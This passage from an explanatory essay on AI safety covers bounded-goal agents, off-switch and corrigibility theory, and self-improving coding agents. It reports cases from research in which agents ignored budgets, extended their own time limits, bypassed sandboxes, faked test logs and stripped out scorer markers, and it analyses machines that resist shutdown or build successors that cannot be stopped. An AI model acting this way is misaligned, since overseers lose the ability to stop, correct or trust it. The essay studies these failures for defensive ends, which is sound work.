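because the maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes does not. Creating a maximiser therefore meets the threshold whenever continuing as a satisficer would. If working out a good plan is hard and self-modification is easy, it may also be the simpler option.

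The essay's title overstates what this inequality proves. A satisficer that can already meet its target has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one.

A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer does have a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse and take ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would take the ten, for an expected total of nine, so Sally can meet her target only by rewriting herself as one. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy before the toss would not need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would act just as a maximiser does.

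MIRI answers that creating a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If the base contains such an action once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent takes it at most once in 1,000. This answer depends on the action being rare in the base, but AI engineers routinely train systems to maximise a score. A base drawn from their actions would include many maximisers, and somebody would have to recognise the dangerous ones before removing them.

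*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself, or to build new agents that quantilize. The quantilizer's designers could separately require successors to keep the rule, much as others have tried to make successors keep an off switch.

Asking for less may not remove the incentive to gain power either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that power-seeking is common among decision rules whose choices change readily when their goal changes. The rules it analyses include quantilization. Taylor's design limits power-seeking only to the extent that seizing resources is rare in the base distribution.

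### Ranges with an upper end

Another response to Armstrong is to put a ceiling on the target as well as a floor. A maximiser would then overshoot, so creating one would no longer meet the goal. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several co-authors have developed such agents. The simplest version in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* makes the expected value of some variable equal a given number.

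*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several variables. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable combinations of expected results. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent then has no reason to buy an eleventh piece or to drive the price as low as possible.

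With a single variable, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation. Suppose the acceptable range is 4 to 6. The agent picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer chooses. If that action leads to an expected total of 8, the agent looks for another with a lower expected total, such as 2. Choosing between the two with equal probability gives an average of 5. After each step, the agent passes an updated range to the next situation. The method guarantees that the expected total falls within the original range if the agent's model of the world is correct and the range was attainable.

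Many actions usually satisfy the range, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to limit side effects. One of their criteria is deviation from a default policy, which might come from watching people do similar tasks. Another is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it failed or tried to cause disorder. They advise against fully minimising these measures, since a safety score is also a proxy. Their agents choose partly at random, favouring actions with low scores. They reason that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

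These designs weaken Armstrong's argument without defeating it. A target of nine to eleven paperclips rules out a machine that makes as many as possible, but it allows one that devotes unlimited effort to keeping the number in that range, which could be just as dangerous. The range also applies only to the expected result. In the example above, the agent achieves an average of 5 by choosing between actions leading to 2 and 8. Likewise, an agent could meet the paperclip target by taking a 1 per cent chance of releasing a machine that makes 1,000 paperclips and otherwise making none, because the expected total is ten. Dima and colleagues suggest limiting the variance as well, which would penalise that gamble.

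The side-effect criteria offer more direct protection. Building a powerful optimiser would probably raise the disordering potential, and it would depart from any default policy in which people rarely build one. But the agent can only avoid effects that its model of the world represents. The method requires a model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs and the probability of every outcome is known, and nobody has such a model of AI research.

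### Trials on games and language models

There appear to be few published trials of these designs. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising a proxy leads to absurd behaviour. In one, a car must get over a hill but earns proxy reward for being far to the right, so a maximiser stays on the hill and never reaches the finish line. In another, a one-legged robot earns proxy reward for leaning forward and falls over. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

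Carey made 901 recordings of people playing the car task and 3,835 of people playing the robot task, and took 380 pinball recordings from an existing collection. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. On all three tasks, they achieved better true performance than agents trained to maximise the proxy.

Quantilizers compared much less favourably with plain imitation. Only on the robot task did a quantilizer do substantially better than an imitator, and only when it learned from the top 1 per cent of recordings. On the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators trained on all the recordings. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee did not predict where the method would work best. The quantilizers also only approximated the formal design, because they learned from samples and copied them imperfectly.

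Published tests of aspiration-based agents mostly examine whether the calculation is practical. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of variables from one to eight. With d variables, finding the reference plans their method needs took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. They also showed an agent moving around a five-by-five grid for ten steps and ending inside its original range. Neither test gave the agent a chance to build a successor.

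Researchers have borrowed the idea of a threshold for language models' secondary goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* tested SITAlign, which steers a model's answers as it writes them. SITAlign maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as harmlessness, above a set level. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it met the harmlessness threshold, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 it improved the helpfulness result by 22.3 per cent over an existing method for combining goals.

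To show that a threshold could be enough, the researchers had GPT-4 check answers in different score ranges. Scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 classified over 90 per cent of answers scoring at least −12 as harmless. Nearly one in ten answers above that threshold could still be harmful. SITAlign also still maximises its main reward, and the researchers leave open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

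*Beyond Expectations* (2025) deals more directly with rare, severe failures. Its method lets users set the improvement they want at any quantile of the reward, such as the worst 1 per cent of answers, instead of raising only the average. The researchers applied it to conversation and code generation. Like SITAlign, it limits the quality of a model's answers, not how far the model may improve itself.

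Best-of-n sampling comes closer to quantilization. An answer has n chances of being drawn, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as before. This cap did not prevent over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the largest runs allowed harmful answers to become up to 60,000 times as likely.

### Who supplies the base

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that is safe and contains useful actions. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but the guarantee weakens quickly when the system looks for ideas that people rarely have. Suppose one engineer in a million would propose a certain training method. For the quantilizer to have even odds of choosing it, q can be no larger than 2 in a million. With a base risk of 1 in 100,000, the bound on the risk of harm is then 500 per cent, which rules nothing out. The quantilizer also never chooses actions that no person would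 take, because their base probability is zero. A human base therefore limits self-improvement, but at roughly the point where the system would start to outdo the people it learned from.

A generative model, such as a language model trained to predict human text, could supply many more examples. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that this would help much, because filtering such a model's output takes a lot of computation and yields little optimisation. With q = 1 per cent, the system has to draw about 100 samples for each one it keeps, and a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. One reply was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. However, internet text is not obviously a safe training distribution, and open-ended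 self-improvement would need a lot of filtering.

Somebody also has to measure how safe the base is. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions do serious damage, people would have to examine about 300,000 actions, be able to recognise serious damage, and find none.

The easiest replacement for human examples would be the behaviour of the previous AI system, but the upper bound on risk would then rise with each generation. If the first quantilizer has q = 1 per cent and a human base risk of 1 in 100,000, its risk is at most 1 in 1,000 per decision. A second quantilizer with the same q that uses the first as its base has a risk of at most 1 in 10, and a third has no useful bound. Collecting new human examples for each generation would prevent this, as long as people could still do the work.

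## Machines designed to accept being stopped

A bounded target limits the damage that a wrong goal can do, but people may not discover that a goal is wrong until the system is already at work. They then need to be able to switch it off, which is easy with ordinary software but difficult with a system capable enough to take its off switch into account when it plans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a system can do nothing for its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running.

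Researchers have therefore looked for designs that give a machine no reason to resist being switched off. A self-improving machine may build a successor that people need to stop, so the design must also carry over to the machines it builds.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot works for a person and tries to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three options:

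- act at once without asking, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch enabled, even without a rule requiring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

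This works only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If it saw being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

People also make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.8(1 − e) × 10 − 0.2e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

The robot gets 4 by bypassing her, and waiting yields more than that only while her error rate, e, is below one third. If she is wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting yields 3.2, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

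The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes the human can make before waiting becomes the worse choice. With the same payoffs and a probability p that the action is good, waiting beats acting only if the human's error rate e is less than 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the robot still defers |
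|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain of U defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, so its slope π′ measures how closely her decisions follow the action's value. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot's uncertainty σ² shrinks towards zero, the benefit of consulting a fallible person does too, leaving only the loss from her overrides.

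Self-improvement could make machines less likely to accept being stopped, because each new system might be more confident than the last, while people make more mistakes as the work becomes harder to judge. Sometimes the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But an overconfident machine, which is the main reason to have an off switch, would disable the switch by the same calculation.

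Designers cannot solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure of what people want, because a robot that is too unsure does little of value for them. The researchers calculated that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide alone.

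### Learning from interruptions

A machine can learn to avoid being switched off without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted the boxes carried in.

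Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such a learner learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the learner's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings.

Whether the override distorts what the robot learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step, the robot has received a reward r and reached a new situation s′, and it moves its estimate towards a new value:

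- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning estimates the value of a trip outside from the best thing the robot could do there, which is to carry a box. A forced stop doesn't change that, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa uses what the robot actually did, including the stops, so each interruption lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action that its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

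The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start, although their probability may rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They left open whether all algorithms could have the property, including those that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which are usually used for reinforcement learning in language models, among those that lack the property, though a simple modification sometimes provides it.

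Safe interruptibility does not extend to a machine's successors. A safely interruptible machine acts as though no interruption will come, so it has no reason to prepare for one or to spend effort making the next machine interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong recognised that this lack of preparation is a problem for scheduled shutdowns, where people would want the machine to put its work in order first, and thought that these might need a completely different solution.

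### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already made successors part of the problem. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, and they set four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as an off switch, or at least reports the fault.
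4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems. It may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

The fourth condition matters for self-improvement because a machine could meet the other three for as long as it runs and still build a successor that nobody can stop.

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would produce corrigibility. Suppose designers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and to learn by observation what satisfies them. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist being switched off because that would end the supply. Its uncertainty would cover which drug to use, but not whether satisfaction was the right measure. The off-switch game avoids this failure by assuming that the robot's goal is the person's own utility, but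 designers are likely to get that goal wrong.

They also rejected the approach of penalizing a list of specific actions, such as building a successor without an off switch. The machine would still have an incentive to find an action that defeats a penalty's purpose but falls outside its definition. They wanted a design that never creates that incentive.

### Where utility indifference falls short

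One proposal was to combine two utility functions. The machine maximises its normal utility, U_N, until someone presses the shutdown button, then maximises a second function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The reward is hard to set, because the machine gains by preventing the press if it is too low and by causing the press if it is too high, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that people will want to stop it.

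Utility indifference tries to make being stopped and continuing to run exactly equal in value to the machine. LessWrong's *utility indifference* credits a report by Armstrong with the first such proposal, which did not succeed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the aim as including a machine that wants to keep its switch working even when it can modify itself.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine takes an action a, people then decide whether to press the button, and the machine acts once more. If they press it, the machine receives U_S plus a correction:

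f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The correction, f(a), makes the machine's expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the machine gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Once the button is pressed, f(a) is already fixed and cannot affect the machine's last choice. The machine therefore shuts down, because U_S rewards shutting down.

This solves much of the problem for a single machine, but it fails when that machine builds another. Suppose an AI system is writing its successor's program, and a working shutdown command would take a little extra computing time. In this invented example, the successor is worth 99.9 with the command and 100 without it, and U_S is −1,000,000 if someone presses the button and the successor keeps running.

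| | Successor with a shutdown command | Successor without one |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99.9 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99.9 | 1,000,100 |
| Total score if somebody presses it | 99.9 | 100 |

The correction cancels the penalty, so the machine leaves out the shutdown command to gain 0.1. A larger penalty would only produce a larger correction. Soares and colleagues proved that a machine of this kind will not accept any loss, however small, to keep its successors stoppable.

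The design has another flaw, which affects even a machine that builds nothing. Before the decision about the button, the machine chooses as if nobody will press it. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that watching is worth 5. If it instead sets up a small arm to press the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its expected score given no press is then 10, and the correction gives it 10 on tails as well. The machine therefore arranges its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that people would press it.

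According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the successor problem but makes the machine act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They could not say how many resources a machine should devote to keeping its successors stoppable. Devoting none fails, as the table shows, but a machine that put stoppability above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, much as a satisficer can keep checking that it has met its target.

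### Attempts to make successors inherit the switch

Other versions of utility indifference have had similar problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined one in which a machine that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing to run. The machine may still gain by avoiding situations in which someone could press the button, or by modifying itself so that it has no button.

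According to *Human Control* (2023), the problem arises because utility-indifferent agents do not plan for a shutdown instruction, so they may build subagents that ignore one. The paper proves that utility indifference can keep people in control under certain assumptions. The main one is that people stay vigilant and remain able to shut down the agent and any subagents, but a developer would want the design itself to secure much of that.

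The most optimistic result comes from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). A system that maximises a reward function has an incentive to protect that function, which usually raises the fear that it will resist correction. But if the function encodes the shutdown behaviour, the same incentive leads the system to protect the switch and pass it on to successors. The paper argues that its design meets six requirements for corrigibility, including that successors can be stopped, if several conditions hold. For example, people must build certain physical safeguards, and the environment must let the agent act on its incentive to avoid a penalty.

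This approach is hard to apply to today's language models because they do not contain a written reward function that they could protect and copy. A new model gets most of its behaviour from its own training run, so an earlier model could intend to pass on the shutdown property and fail. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies the related question of when an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a new one. Its definition allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later, and it describes corrigibility as an open problem.

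### Preferences that ignore running time

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers the narrower task of designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This definition leaves out successors, but Thornley proves three theorems that show how difficult even this task is.

The first states that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, a machine that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The second suggests that a useful machine will usually have one of these preferences. Take a machine that discovers facts and may find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the machine prefers more facts to fewer, and ranks any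 two outcomes as better, worse or exactly equal, at most 6 of the pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a preference about whether somebody stops it early.

The third theorem shows that a more patient machine, one that gives more weight to the future, will sacrifice more now to control the button later. Patience and fine distinctions between outcomes also make a machine good at long projects such as AI research, so improving a system could make it harder to stop.

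Thornley suggests avoiding the problem by dropping the assumption that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. Under this proposal, the machine has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose a research system completes ten experiments a day and could run for one day or two. It could give up two experiments to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Shut down after one day | Shut down after two days | Expected experiments |
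|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 10 experiments (90% likely) | 20 experiments (10% likely) | 11 |
| Resist shutdown | 8 experiments (10% likely) | 18 experiments (90% likely) | 17 |

A system that maximises the expected number of experiments resists shutdown. A system with the proposed preferences compares only runs of equal length. If it accepts shutdown rather than resisting, it completes 10 experiments instead of 8 in a one-day run and 20 instead of 18 in a two-day run, so it accepts.

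*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a trial in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents came close to the best possible score for each length of game and showed almost no preference between lengths. Thorstad objects that this way of scoring hides a drawback. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

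Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that dangerous machines would be hard to stop. A request to shut down is a sign that something may be badly wrong, and a machine that cares about people's wishes should take it into account. This argument uses the reasoning of the off-switch game and shares its weakness, which is that a machine that is sure enough of its own judgement will learn little from the request. Since 2025, some language models have failed to comply with shutdown in tests, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would also fail to comply when a catastrophe was at stake.

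In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down, rather than one that is neutral about it. Such a machine would have no interest in its own survival. The goal would also serve as a trip wire, because a system that became able to shut itself down would do so and reveal that ability. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson believe they can overcome this objection.

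*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) draws on the off-switch game and Thornley's approach. It models a person who sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with her preferences about its tasks. The machine's preferences about tasks and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

None of these proposals gives a machine a clear reason to put an off switch in its successor. An exact copy of one of Thornley's machines would accept shutdown, but self-improvement produces systems that differ from their makers. Adding a switch to a new system takes some work and does nothing for the original machine's task, so a machine that pursues only that task, regardless of how long it runs, would leave the switch out. People would then have to train each new generation to accept shutdown and test it again, or keep the switch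 outside the program so that the machine writing the successor does not decide whether to include it.

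## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

Since 2023, researchers have built small coding agents that write their own successors. Each agent edits the program around a language model, and the edited version makes the next edit. The model itself stays the same. People can stop such an agent by ending its process, so the experiments did not depend on corrigibility. The problems came from limits and scores that the agents could edit.

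This work was inspired by the Gödel machine, a program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the change is worth making. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) notes that a testing tool that helps an agent in one setting may confuse it in another. Practical systems therefore try each change and measure the result, so they are only as reliable as that measurement.

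### Two early systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. An improver is also a piece of code, so the researchers ran it on itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is an improver's average score on a set of practice tasks. With GPT-4, the improvers got better over the first three rounds. One of them also beat the original improver on five kinds of task not used in its development. On a type of logic puzzle, for example, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12 per cent of runs gained at least 3 per cent.

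*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. The system proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote code to test them, ran the experiments and wrote papers on the results. It could edit the scripts that ran its experiments, although it was not designed to rewrite itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2025, Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia combined self-editing with a form of artificial evolution. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with one agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps.

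1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest candidates face a further 140.
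5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent in step 1 is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once it has four working children, its chance falls to a fifth of what it was.

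Keeping agents that scored worse than their parents helped the system improve. The best agent had two such agents among its ancestors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the system made almost no progress.

### Gains and costs

The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks. The improvements were ordinary engineering changes, such as replacing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

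On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. More likely, the highest-scoring agent was selected partly because it got lucky on those tasks, which is the mildest form of Goodhart's law.

Comparison runs on SWE-bench indicate how much of the gain came from self-improvement.

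| Version | Best SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% |
| Full system | 50.0% |

Nearly two thirds of the 30-point gain appeared even when the starting agent made every change. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that better agents also made better changes, but this evidence is limited because the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version with only the starting agent making changes cost about $10,000.

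The changes carried over unevenly to other models. When the researchers replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point each.

### What people kept fixed

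The agents could change their own prompts, tools and working methods. People fixed the rest:

- the language models, whose weights never changed
- the benchmarks and the schedule of tests
- the archive and the formula for picking parents
- the number of rounds
- the sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited network access, and a time limit on every run inside it.

These were limits on resources and scope. The rule closest to a limit on capability barred agents with a perfect score from becoming parents, but no agent came close to a perfect score in the coding experiments. A program outside the agents counted the rounds and ended the run. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the resulting agents.

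Later systems give agents control over more of what people had fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the likely success of its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its scorers together with its agents. In this respect it goes further than the other systems, and it is a step towards the self-rewritten scorers that worry Chen and colleagues most.

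### Tampering with budgets, safeguards and evidence

All three research projects recorded cases in which a system changed a limit or a measurement instead of doing the task better.

The first kind of target was the budget. Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scorer. When they stated these limits without strictly enforcing them, most of the early programs complied. But the programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Other versions removed the written limits, with simplification as the stated reason. The researchers then enforced the budget through the software object used to access the model, and at least one proposed program tried to create a new object with a larger budget.

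When The AI Scientist ran into its time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) shows one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system's code kept relaunching the system until a person had to intervene. A third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving its progress at every step. This was probably just wasteful programming, but on a shared computer it would have had the same effect as a deliberate attempt to take up space.

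The second target was a safeguard, the sandbox in which a program ran its tests. Zelikman and colleagues asked for 10,000 independent improvements to the program. A simple text search found that 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's proposals apparently bypassed the sandbox, compared with 0.12 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Adding a written warning did not reduce the rate for either model. Any reason included in a proposal was efficiency or something similar, and the researchers caution that a model's "intent" is ill-defined.

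A rate of 0.42 per cent sounds low, but it adds up. If each of 80 proposals independently had that chance of disabling a safeguard, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁸⁰ ≈ 29 per cent.

Selection can then make matters worse, because one proposal is enough if the unsafeguarded version scores higher and becomes the parent of later versions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the clearest case of tampering with evidence. The model in its agents sometimes made up results for tools it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a fake log in which the agent's code passed its tests. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as though the tests had been run.

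The researchers tried to make the system fix this fault. They had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the scorer treated that text as an imitation of a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by honest means, including removing false tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which its instructions told it not to change. It could still invent results, but the scorer could no longer detect them.

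Zhang and colleagues hid the scorer from the agents and found that tampering was more common when they left it visible. Hiding it didn't prevent all tampering, because the scorer's evidence came from code that the agents could edit.

People caught the tampering by reviewing the archive, which records every change. Sakana AI calls this case easy to detect and says preventing such attempts needs more work. The company says the system removed the markers "in some cases", which is too vague to estimate a rate from.

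### Putting the controls out of reach

These findings suggest that the system should not have write access to the scorer, the budget or the evidence that the scorer reads, as well as the stop command. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own harness, while a separate program, the kernel, controls the experiment. The kernel runs each proposed solution itself instead of relying on the agent's report. It keeps the hidden tests, scorers and access credentials out of the agent's sandbox. If an edit changes a kernel file by even one byte, the kernel rejects it before grading. When an agent reaches its spending limit, the kernel shuts it down at its next call to the model.

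This design would have blocked several of the earlier failures. An invented test log would not have counted as evidence, and a program trying to increase its allowance would have needed credentials it did not have. The kernel also holds back any self-modification with an unusually large gain until someone has reviewed it. That review might well have caught the agent that jumped to a perfect score in two modifications, but a small gain from cheating could still go undetected.

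Protecting the scorer does not correct mistakes in it. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, a program that had not altered the scorer returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scorer reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. A wrong but plausible score might have gone unnoticed.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent's code doesn't undo everything the agent has done. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects that a system's recovery plan was designed to reverse. It doesn't recover money that an agent has spent, for example. The paper recommends giving agents the least access they need, for a limited time, and requiring separate authorisation for actions with serious consequences. An agent that builds itself a new tool should not automatically gain permission to use it.

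Such protections also depend on how people choose to run the system. A person must approve a new scorer before the Infinity Machine can use it, except in autonomous mode, where an automatic check replaces that approval.

### Does a boundary have to be outside?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang claim to prove that no safety rule inside a fully self-modifying program is guaranteed to survive. In their model, a program contains a complete description of itself. At each step, it reads its own source code e, simulates it for up to T steps (f_T), evaluates the result (V) and applies a modification (M). The output is the next program:

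e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Their main theorem is that a finite series of modifications can turn any such program into any other, and that every part of the code can change along the way. This includes a safety rule and the evaluator that might veto a change to it. They conclude that only an enforcement boundary that the program cannot write to can preserve the rule unconditionally.

In the proof, the program has an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through every possible string of text, shortest first. The program stores each string as data. Eventually one of them is the source code of the target program, and one more step installs it. The program can also replace the part that does the rewriting by storing a new version, handing control to it and then overwriting the old one.

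The paper acknowledges that one of its assumptions clearly does not fit current agents, which can rewrite their harness but not the model inside it. This doesn't matter much for the practical conclusion, because the editable budgets, safeguards and markers were all in ordinary code.

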